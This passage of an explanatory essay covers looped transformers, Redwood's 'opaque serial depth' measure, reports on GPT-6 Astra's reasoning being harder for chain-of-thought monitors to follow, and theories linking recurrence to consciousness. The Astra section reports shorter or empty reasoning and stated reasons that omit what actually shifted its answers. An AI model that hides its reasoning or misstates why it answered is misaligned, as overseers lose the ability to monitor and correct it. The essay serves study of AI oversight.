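
The two methods gave very different results for the same vectors. Someone who used only the logit lens on the fourth layer might have concluded that the model was not doing arithmetic. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer encodes information in an unusual way because both the next loop and the closing layers must be able to use its output.

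They then chose 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, with single digits for both the intermediate result and the answer. For 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should have become prominent before 7. Instead, both quickly became more prominent in the first few loops, and the final answer was generally ahead. In most problems the order reversed around the sixth loop. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but the team did not investigate further.

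More loops did not make up for the lack of written steps either. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K questions immediately, it scored 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under the same strict marking. The large gain that Geiping and colleagues found on this test therefore came from loops and writing together. Loops seem to have made Huginn better at producing each written step, but not able to do many steps without writing them out.

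There is still a good argument that a model like Huginn should be easier to interpret than most. The number of loops varied in training, so the closing layers had to be able to predict from the state after any loop. The coda lens, applied at the end of a loop, therefore gives exactly the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there. There is no such guarantee for the middle layers of an ordinary transformer or for the first three layers of Huginn's block. This would explain why the coda lens produced numbers from the fourth layer but not from the first.

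However, the readouts show only what the model would output if it stopped. The state also has to carry information for the next loop, and training never required that part to resemble words. In the example of 2 × 3 + 1, the state might hold the 6 in a form that the closing layers ignore. The readouts could then be 5, 7, 7 and 7, which would accurately show the model's answer at each loop but not how it arrived at 7. It is safer to treat them as provisional answers than as a hidden chain of thought.

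Geiping and colleagues plotted how the state moves. For many tokens, it settled at a fixed point. For some others, it followed an orbit, as it did for the "3" in a maths problem about a 3-egg omelette. Sometimes it kept drifting in one direction, which they suggest the model could use to count its loops. These patterns come from a small number of examples, and the team did not change an orbit to see whether the answer depended on it.

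An intervention on a looped model would also be harder to interpret than one on Coconut. A researcher could transplant a state from one problem into another, as Aswal and colleagues did with Coconut's thoughts. But Huginn receives the question again on every loop, so it might recover, just as the averaging loop returns to 8 after someone moves its state to 20. A failed transplant would therefore not show that the state was unimportant. The Sokoban network recovered similarly when researchers stopped editing its plan. Making the change just before the last loop, or repeating it on every loop, would be better. A task with known intermediate results would also help, such as the permutations that a looped transformer has to follow in *Inside the Loop* (2026).

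The same tendency to recover limits how well Huginn's loop can serve as memory. The model starts each new token from random numbers and can draw on its earlier computation only through attention. When Geiping and colleagues instead started each token from the final state of the previous one, the model needed one or two fewer loops to settle. Some of the earlier computation was therefore reusable, but the loop mainly serves as working space for the current prediction.

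### Calculating opaque serial depth

Since the state is so hard to read, it would be useful to know how much unseen reasoning a design allows. Opaque serial depth measures this as the length of the longest serial computation that does not pass through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it using circuits, which break a calculation into simple operations, each on one or two numbers. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before.

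They work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time, adds the results and applies the function. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums, so this layer takes four steps. The output takes three, one for multiplying and two for adding. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

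Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so researchers calculate an upper bound from a circuit they can describe. They also have to limit the circuit's size. Otherwise a lookup table of the answers to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, and even a model that did a lot of serial reasoning would appear to do very little.

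For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research give the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The width is how many numbers there are in a hidden vector, and the context is how many tokens the model can take in. The logarithms come from the long sums in each layer, and the 17 covers the remaining operations.

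In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context length are 13 and 20. Each layer therefore has a depth of (4 × 13) + 20 + 17 = 89, and the whole model has a depth of 60 × 89 = 5,340. Running the layers twice gives 10,680, the same as for 120 ordinary layers. Doubling the width instead would add only four steps per layer and give 5,580. Width and context length affect depth only through their logarithms, so even very large ordinary models have a fairly modest depth, and loops can increase it much faster.

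The same formula gives a depth of roughly 81 per layer for Huginn, which has a width of 5,280 and a training context of 4,096 tokens. The estimates leave out the small extra step that combines the state with the input on each loop.

| Model | Layers run | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers | 60 | 5,340 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 120 | 10,680 |
| 120 layers | 120 | 10,680 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 132 | 10,692 |
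| Huginn, 64 loops | 260 | 21,060 |

With 64 loops, this small model has more opaque serial depth than the 17,000 steps that Sheffield and colleagues give as the maximum for open models that reason in text. Yet it scored only 4.7% on GSM8K without written reasoning. Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on hidden reasoning, and that limit can be very loose. Once the state has reached a fixed point, further loops add depth without changing the answer. The measure can also count steps that matter little. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to long chains of operations that each take very little compute, and they consider this a flaw in their definition.

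The measure can also err in the other direction, because it depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and the developers have not since added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts. This rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model, but it also means that a model's reasoning can become harder to follow while its depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to report depth alongside direct tests of how much a model's written reasoning reveals.

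### Reports and statements about Astra's design

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The news site The Information reported on the model that month, and Gizmodo discussed the report in an article on how much harder Astra's reasoning is to monitor. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some of the reporting suggests that Astra may be a looped transformer. The possibility alarmed researchers who rely on written reasoning to oversee AI systems, since a loop would let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Redwood published a first version of its measure on 10 September and has also proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

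Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to these concerns by saying that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not say in the quoted statement whether Astra has a loop.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra may be a looped transformer | Press reports |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI's chief scientist |
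| Its depth may be two or three times that of earlier OpenAI models | An estimate by Redwood |
| Its written reasoning reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests |

If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the designs that worry Redwood most. A model that carried a hidden state through a whole text, or ran all its layers dozens of times, would be far deeper than GPT-4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model that stored hidden vectors in a lasting memory and processed them again later might have no fixed limit on its depth. But the figure is compatible with a small number of loops. Repeated layers add as much depth as ordinary ones, so comparing depths can't distinguish them.

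The choice of GPT-4 for comparison also matters. Suppose GPT-4's depth was 10,000 and that of Astra's immediate predecessor was 7,000 (both figures are made up). Astra's depth could then be anything from 5,000 to 20,000, which is almost three times its predecessor's. Redwood's estimate follows this reasoning. Open models got only slightly deeper in the years after GPT-4, so OpenAI's models may not have got much deeper either, and some may have been shallower. Even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual rate. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs compare them with a published one. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so nobody outside the company can convert Pachocki's statement into a number of steps.

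### How much Astra's written reasoning reveals

OpenAI has been much more open about its test results for the model. It acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, and gives the details in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, it carried out a task, and a second model, the monitor, then answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the monitor might have to say whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, or which steps Astra had used to solve a maths problem. The monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions and final answers, or both.

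The score is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of other cases in which it correctly reports that nothing happened. A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that always raises the alarm scores 0.

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
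| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length. This pattern fits a model that has less need to write out its reasoning.

In two of the tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's even when it was just as long. One of these tests used health questions that involve a patient's opinion. Changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. Longer reasoning would not help a monitor much in such cases.

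Astra's better result for actions and final answers partly reflects a real improvement. On two tests, its final answers more often acknowledged using the information added to the prompt. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to mistakes the monitor made about GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off. In this mode, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number as the answer and so leave it nowhere to write its steps. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long they take people, may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this mode to customers, but the ability also matters when Astra writes out its reasoning, because it can leave out any step that it can do without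 writing it down.

We would expect both findings if Astra had more hidden depth. In Saunshi and colleagues' language models, a single extra loop noticeably improved accuracy on maths problems. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the decline is unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

The same results could also come from a larger model or better training. Training can teach a model to fit several steps of reasoning into one pass without changing its architecture or adding to its opaque serial depth. Increasing Huginn's loops from 4 to 256 raised its GSM8K score without written reasoning by less than two points, which gives some reason to doubt that doubling or tripling depth would by itself increase the length of tasks tenfold. However, Huginn is a small and lightly trained model, and Astra may make much better use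 of its depth.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain why Astra has more control over the form of its written reasoning. It found that this control increased along with the ability to reason without written steps, but its statement about architecture covers only the control. A loop could therefore still have contributed to Astra's ability to reason without writing. Separating the effect of the loop from that of size and training requires a matched comparison model that does the same amount of computation without reusing its layers.

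## Does recurrence make a network a model of thinking?

If GPT-6 Astra does contain a loop, it can do more computing before each word, but that alone would not make its computing similar to human or animal thinking. The comparison involves three separate claims about recurrent networks: that they can compute whatever minds compute, that they compute it the way brains do, and that they are conscious, a property some theories tie to recurrence. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network could have all the abilities of a mind but work quite differently, or work the same way without being conscious.

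### What a loop can compute

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any procedure a real computer can. They calculated that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

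A fixed set of units can replace an endless tape only if their activations can have any number of digits. The network stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position in one number, q, and the tape to the right in another. Each number works as a stack, so the network can read, add or remove only the top item. Each number is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The function f raises totals below 0 to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1.

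| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a 1 on top of a 0 | 3/4 + 1/16 | q = 0.8125 |
| Read the top item | f(4q − 2) = f(1.25) | 1 |
| Remove the 1 | 4q − 3 | q = 0.25, a stack with a single 0 |
| Add another 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | q = 0.3125, a stack with two 0s |

The proof also implies that no general procedure can determine whether such a network will ever reach a fixed point from a given starting state. Methods like Sussillo and Barak's can find fixed points in many networks, but they can't be guaranteed to work for all of them.

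If thinking is a kind of computation, some recurrent network can in principle do it. But real networks store numbers with a limited number of digits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a stack of this kind overflows a 32-bit number after about 15 items. The proof also allows the network unlimited steps after it has read its input, whereas networks in practice usually take one step per word. Training is also unlikely to produce such carefully arranged weights.

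With limited precision, simple recurrent networks are much weaker. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that they can recognise exactly the same sets of strings as finite-state machines, like those van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their trained networks. Weiss and co-authors showed that gates can make a network more powerful, and that LSTMs and GRUs are less alike than people had assumed. An LSTM can count, for example to check that a string has as many a's as b's, by keeping a cell's input and forget gates at 1, adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. A GRU cannot count this way because its new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range.

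Trained networks differed in the same way. Weiss et al. trained both kinds of network, with ten units each, on strings of up to 100 a's followed by the same number of b's. The LSTM worked up to 256 of each, while the GRU accepted strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. On random test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. Even the LSTM's counting was slightly inexact. A cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b is off by 1 after 100 of each.

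Any device with a fixed amount of memory, including a laptop, is strictly a finite-state machine. Classifications like this are useful for comparing designs, but they are little help in judging whether a design resembles a mind.

Loops give a network less of an advantage over transformers than one might expect. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state". They prove that an idealised transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, so what it can compute depends on how many tokens it may write.

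| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Not all finite-state machines, if a standard conjecture holds |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These results assume a slightly modified transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also includes experiments on four arithmetic problems. On the three inherently serial problems, transformers could represent the right answer only when they wrote out their steps.

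Computing power is therefore a weak reason to prefer recurrent networks as models of thought. The theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, and training often fails to find them, as the experiments on systematicity showed.

### Feedback in the visual cortex

The brain has loops. In the ventral stream, the chain of areas that recognises objects, every forward connection has at least one backward or sideways connection alongside it. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested whether these loops matter for recognition. They collected hundreds of "challenge" images that monkeys and people recognised better than feedforward networks did, then recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the end of the ventral stream.

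The object's identity became readable from IT activity about 30 milliseconds later for challenge images than for control images that the monkeys found equally easy. Feedforward networks predicted about 50% of the variance in the earliest IT responses, but less than 20% at 150 to 200 milliseconds, when the object's identity became readable for many challenge images.

Feedback would produce a delay, but a delay could have other causes. In 2021, Kar and James DiCarlo used a drug to silence parts of the monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex while they recorded from IT. The late IT responses then carried less information about the object, and the monkeys did worse on the images that normally took longer to solve. Their IT activity and mistakes became more like a feedforward network's. This is good causal evidence that feedback helps monkeys recognise difficult images.

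Studies of people use backward masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that it disrupts feedback. According to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, masks impair recognition more for partly hidden objects. Responses that identify these objects also appear 50 to 100 milliseconds later than usual. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines electrical recordings from 31 people with brain scans of 27. Recurrent activity first affected early visual cortex and then an object-selective area, where it shifted the code towards more complex features.

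Kar's team found that very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent networks both predicted the late IT responses better than ordinary feedforward networks did. Extra layers can apparently replace some of what loops do, so adding loops to an artificial network doesn't necessarily make it a better model of vision.

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, and people chose which of eight things it showed, such as a cat or a bus. The researchers hid parts of the objects, cluttered the backgrounds or scrambled the images, all of which earlier studies had linked to recurrent processing. They also built two deeper feedforward networks with about as many parameters as recurrent ones.

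Accuracy depended mainly on a network's size rather than on whether it had loops, even for the difficult images. Larger networks also matched people more closely in which kinds of image were hard. Among the recurrent networks, though, the larger ones were worse at reproducing which objects people mistook for which. The study tested only a few kinds of loop, and the researchers cite other work in which recurrent networks predicted human reaction times better than feedforward networks of the same size. So although feedback matters in the brain, the loops in these networks may not serve the same function.

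### Learning without backpropagation through time

Even a network with the right recurrent connections may have learned to use them in a way that no brain could. Backpropagation through time stores every past activation and sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward. A brain would need a separate set of connections to carry the errors back, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that would keep the two sets matched.

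In 1989, Ronald Williams and David Zipser described real-time recurrent learning, a method that removes the backward pass. It keeps a record of how each weight has affected each unit as the network runs. But a network of 100 fully connected units has 10,000 recurrent weights, so it would need a million records and would have to update all of them at every step. If the brain used this method, a connection would also need information about neurons it does not touch.

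Later methods keep only the part of the record that is available at the connection itself. The best known is probably e-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues published in 2020. Each connection has a trace, e, that fades over time:

e_t = a · e_(t-1) + d_t

change in weight = −η · Σ L_t e_t

Here d_t is the weight's direct effect on the receiving neuron at step t, and a is how much of that neuron's state carries over to the next step. L_t is a learning signal that indicates whether the neuron was too active or not active enough, and η sets the size of the change. Suppose a is 0.9 and a weight has a direct effect of 1 at the first step and none afterward. If the learning signal arrives at the tenth step, the trace is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the weight changes 39% as much as it would have if the same signal had arrived at the first step.

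The trace follows a weight's influence through the neuron it feeds but ignores routes that pass through other neurons and back. This makes it an approximation, although in Bellec's experiments it came close to backpropagation through time on several tasks. The learning signal still has to reach each neuron. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that feedforward networks can learn even when fixed random connections carry the errors back, and James Murray combined random feedback with local traces in recurrent networks in 2019. Thomas Miconi's 2017 method needs only a reward at the end of each trial, and it can train networks on tasks similar to those given to monkeys.

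These methods answer the objection that nothing like a trained recurrent network could develop in a brain. There is less evidence that brains use any one of them. The choice of method may also affect which mechanism a network develops. Most of the networks Pagan and colleagues trained relied mainly on the same mechanism, but a more local learning rule might produce a different one.

### Predicting how people read

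Language offers a more direct comparison between recurrent networks and transformers. Researchers often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4, the word has a surprisal of 2 bits, and if the probability is 1/64, the surprisal is 6 bits. People read surprising words more slowly, and these words produce a larger N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. If one model's surprisal predicts reading times and N400 sizes better than another's, the first model's probabilities are probably closer to human readers' expectations.

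Like people, recurrent networks take in a sentence one word at a time and cannot store all of it exactly. In *Human Sentence Processing: Recurrence or Attention?* (2021), Danny Merkx and Stefan Frank tested whether this helps the networks predict human reading, comparing GRUs with small transformers trained on the same text. The transformers better predicted how long people took to read when they pressed a key to see each new word, and better predicted N400 responses, but had no clear advantage in predicting eye movements. Merkx and Frank took this as support for theories in which readers use cues to retrieve earlier words from memory, which is a little like attention.

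In the same year, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings in *The neural architecture of language*. In one set of brain scans, the best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the variance that any model could be expected to explain. That ceiling was low, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32, because the scans were noisy. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better (a correlation of 0.44). The recurrent models did less well, but they also differed from the transformers in size and training data, so the study was not a controlled test of recurrence.

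These scores are also easy to inflate. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. When researchers assign scans to training and test sets at random, neighbouring moments end up in both, and a model can score well just because brain activity changes slowly. They also found that sentence length and position in the passage explained why untrained transformers could predict brain activity, a result that had seemed to favour the transformer architecture.

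James Michaelov, Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen ran a better-matched comparison in *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024). They used transformers and two newer recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, with up to about 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The recurrent models matched transformers of similar size at predicting reading times and N400 responses, and sometimes did better. Attention itself therefore probably did not cause the transformers' earlier advantage.

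Memory limits may matter more than the choice between recurrent networks and transformers. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that surprisal from transformers fits human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the fit gets worse with further training, especially in larger models. These models predict rare words more accurately than people do. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues had already found that restricting how much of the context a model can use makes it more like a human reader. William Timkey and Tal Linzen combined the two designs by giving a recurrent network a single attention head. The resulting model reproduced some of the errors people make when similar words interfere with each other. This combination seems more promising as a model of human reading than either a fixed state alone or a perfect record of the text.

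All of these measures concern how people process sentences as they read, so they provide little evidence about planning or reasoning. The evidence on those is weaker and includes the small correlations with human thinking times in the maze task.

### Lamme's theory and the unfolding argument

According to some theories, conscious experience requires recurrence, whatever role recurrence plays in intelligence. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed the best known of these, recurrent processing theory. When an image appears, activity sweeps from early visual areas to higher ones in about a tenth of a second. Lamme argues that this sweep is unconscious however far it travels, and that the person consciously sees the image only when higher areas send signals back to early ones and the two interact.

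Masking experiments are part of the evidence. A mask can disrupt feedback while leaving much of the forward sweep intact, and people then say they did not see the first image. Lamme also argues that feedback within the visual areas is enough for experience, and that frontal areas are necessary only for reporting it. That part of the theory is very hard to test because it implies that people can have experiences they cannot report.

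In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used this and other theories to draw up 14 indicators of consciousness in AI systems. Their working assumption was that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness. Two of the indicators come from recurrent processing theory. One is that the parts of the system that process its input use algorithmic recurrence, meaning they apply the same operation repeatedly. The other is that these parts produce organised, integrated representations of a scene. The first is easy to satisfy. The Sokoban network does so every time it processes the board, and even the two-unit parity counter does. Algorithmic recurrence alone is therefore very weak evidence of consciousness, and Butlin and Long did not treat any single indicator as decisive.

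Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that theories such as Lamme's cannot be scientific at all. Their unfolding argument relies on the fact that researchers can unroll a loop into a feedforward chain. It has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness depends on physical measurements, above all on what people report or do.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
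3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it examines their insides.
4. Researchers cannot use brain activity to decide in advance who is conscious, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

Doerig and colleagues argue that theories that make recurrence necessary for consciousness are either false or untestable. Their targets are recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Suppose a recurrent system reports seeing red. Its unrolled, feedforward copy would give the same report. If the copy is conscious too, recurrence isn't necessary and the theories are false. If it isn't, no experiment could show the difference, so the theories are untestable.

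Critics of the second premise point out that an unrolled chain matches a loop only for a set number of steps, while a brain receives input continuously and never reaches a last stage. Marius Usher argued in 2021 that the equivalence covers only fixed relations between inputs and outputs, not how the two systems behave over time or respond to damage. The parity counter illustrates his point about damage. If unit B stops working in the loop, the answers for 1, 0, 1, 1 change from 1, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1. If B fails only in the second copy of the unrolled chain, all four answers stay correct. But this difference shows only which system has the loop, which nobody disputed, and not which one is conscious.

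The counter is also more efficient, since it needs only two units to process a million digits, while the chain needs two million. This could explain why evolution produced brains with loops, and it makes an unrolled brain practically impossible. But the argument only requires that an unrolled copy be possible in principle, and inefficiency would not obviously make a system unconscious.

Defenders of integrated information theory mostly object to the role the argument gives to reports. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that researchers can develop a theory on healthy people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports are unreliable. In their view, two systems with the same behaviour can differ in consciousness because they differ in physical structure. Scientists do extend theories to unobservable cases in this way, but the evidence from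 healthy people would fit equally well with a theory in which some other property of brains matters, so it doesn't single out recurrence.

The argument may also prove too much, because similar reasoning threatens most theories that depend on what happens inside a system. A sufficiently large table of stored answers could match any system's behaviour over a limited period. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel made a general version of this point in 2021. The unfolding argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that behaviour can show that loops have a special role, but a weaker reason to conclude that they have none.

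### A workspace inside a feedforward pass

Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a function rather than directly to loops. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, for example for speech, memory or planning. This involves a process called ignition. If a stimulus is strong enough, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely about 250 milliseconds later. Otherwise, the activity dies away.

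Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that their employer, Anthropic, had developed. They began with information that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This is the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change in that layer's hidden vector on the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions. Combined with the model's output weights, it gives a direction in the hidden state for each word the model might say. "J-space" is the team's name for the hidden states made from a small number of these directions.

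The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. Gurnee's team asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then changed its hidden state to represent a different example. When they changed only the part of the concept inside the J-space, the new example was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. This happened in 5% of trials when they changed only the part outside the J-space, at the same strength.

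Other processing largely bypassed the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish when asked. Removing most of the J-space's contents had little effect on answering multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage, but it reduced accuracy on questions that combine two facts to almost zero. These causal interventions are strong evidence that the large model they tested has a small store of information with a special role in reporting and flexible reasoning.

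The team also looked for ignition. They gave the model mixtures of the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through, the state switched sharply to one country or the other.

For example, layers could do this without a loop if each one replaced a value h with 2h − 0.5 and limited the result to between 0 and 1.

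| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly below half | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Slightly above half | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1 |

A loop that applied this rule five times would give the same results. The feedforward pass then ends, but the loop could keep running and hold the value at 1, because 1 is a fixed point of the rule.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory, think this difference matters. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research" but say that ignition still needs to be fully demonstrated. They suggest showing a model images at gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. They also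 point out that the model has almost no self-sustaining recurrent activity. A brain at rest keeps producing patterns of activity, which change under anaesthesia or in sleep, but a transformer with nothing to process has no equivalent.

Gurnee's team acknowledges that depth might replace some of the brain's recurrence. Applying this idea to Lamme's theory, the team suggests that conscious perception may require enough serial processing, and that loops are just how a brain with a fixed number of areas achieves it. If so, a deep enough transformer could meet the requirement. This would substantially change Lamme's theory, though, because he holds that a forward sweep is unconscious however far it travels. The experiments show that a feedforward pass can perform several functions of a workspace, but they cannot show which version of the theory is right. Gurnee's team takes no position on whether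 the model has any experience.

### Ignition in a small looped model

A looped model might seem closer to what these theories describe. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) examined one with 30 million parameters. It had learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities and had to answer questions that required chaining up to ten of these facts. Its training included no human language.

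The correct answer usually took the lead after one loop when the question needed one fact, and after four loops when it needed ten. In a typical question with five facts, the correct answer jumped from about half as probable as the strongest wrong answer to about 750 times as probable in a single loop, and it nearly always kept the lead afterward. Lam-Muir selected the loop in which the correct answer first took the lead, so only the size of the jump is evidence that the change was sudden. He compared it with the changes at 71 steps where the correct answer was similarly close to the lead but did not take it. The typical jump was 8.0 points on the model's logarithmic scale, while 90% of the changes at the comparison steps were no larger than 3.2.

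The model's internal activity looked less like a workspace. When Lam-Muir decoded the hidden state through the model's output layer, the answers to the intermediate steps never became prominent. After the jump, the state mostly grew in length without changing direction, and the output layer ignores length. He concluded that the ignition happens where the model reads out its answer, and that there was no sign of information being broadcast to other processes.

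As with Huginn, the output layer may not be able to decode an intermediate result that later loops can use. Lam-Muir also did not test whether the jump affects later computation. The study covers one small model and one kind of task, and its two training runs began from the same random seed. Still, it shows that a loop can develop a sudden, stable commitment to an answer without a detectable workspace and without human descriptions of minds to imitate. Ignition of this kind is therefore weak evidence of a workspace by itself.

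### Does reading back one's own words count?

An ordinary transformer has one loop, because each word it generates becomes part of its input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs show that this counts as recurrence in terms of computing power. The loop also resembles the one in Jordan's 1986 network, which took its own outputs as input.

Some evidence suggests that written words can partly substitute for the J-space. When Gurnee's team removed most of the J-space's contents, the model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer immediately. The team attributes this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. They suggest that writing and rereading might count as part of the model's workspace, with unlimited serial depth but a narrow channel between one token and the next. Dehaene and Naccache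 also accept that a model has such a dynamic loop as long as it keeps writing.

A standard transformer reads back the words it generates, but this is a poor match for the feedback in Lamme's theory. In the visual cortex, higher areas change how lower areas respond to the same image. In a standard transformer, a new word can affect how the model processes later words, but the stored results for earlier words never change. If the model misread a sentence, it can write a correction, but it cannot revise its original representation. A looped transformer comes closer, because it feeds the results of later layers back to earlier ones while it is still processing the same word.

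People also use words this way when they take notes or talk themselves through a problem. But a person can keep thinking after they stop talking, whereas an ordinary transformer stops computing when it stops producing tokens.
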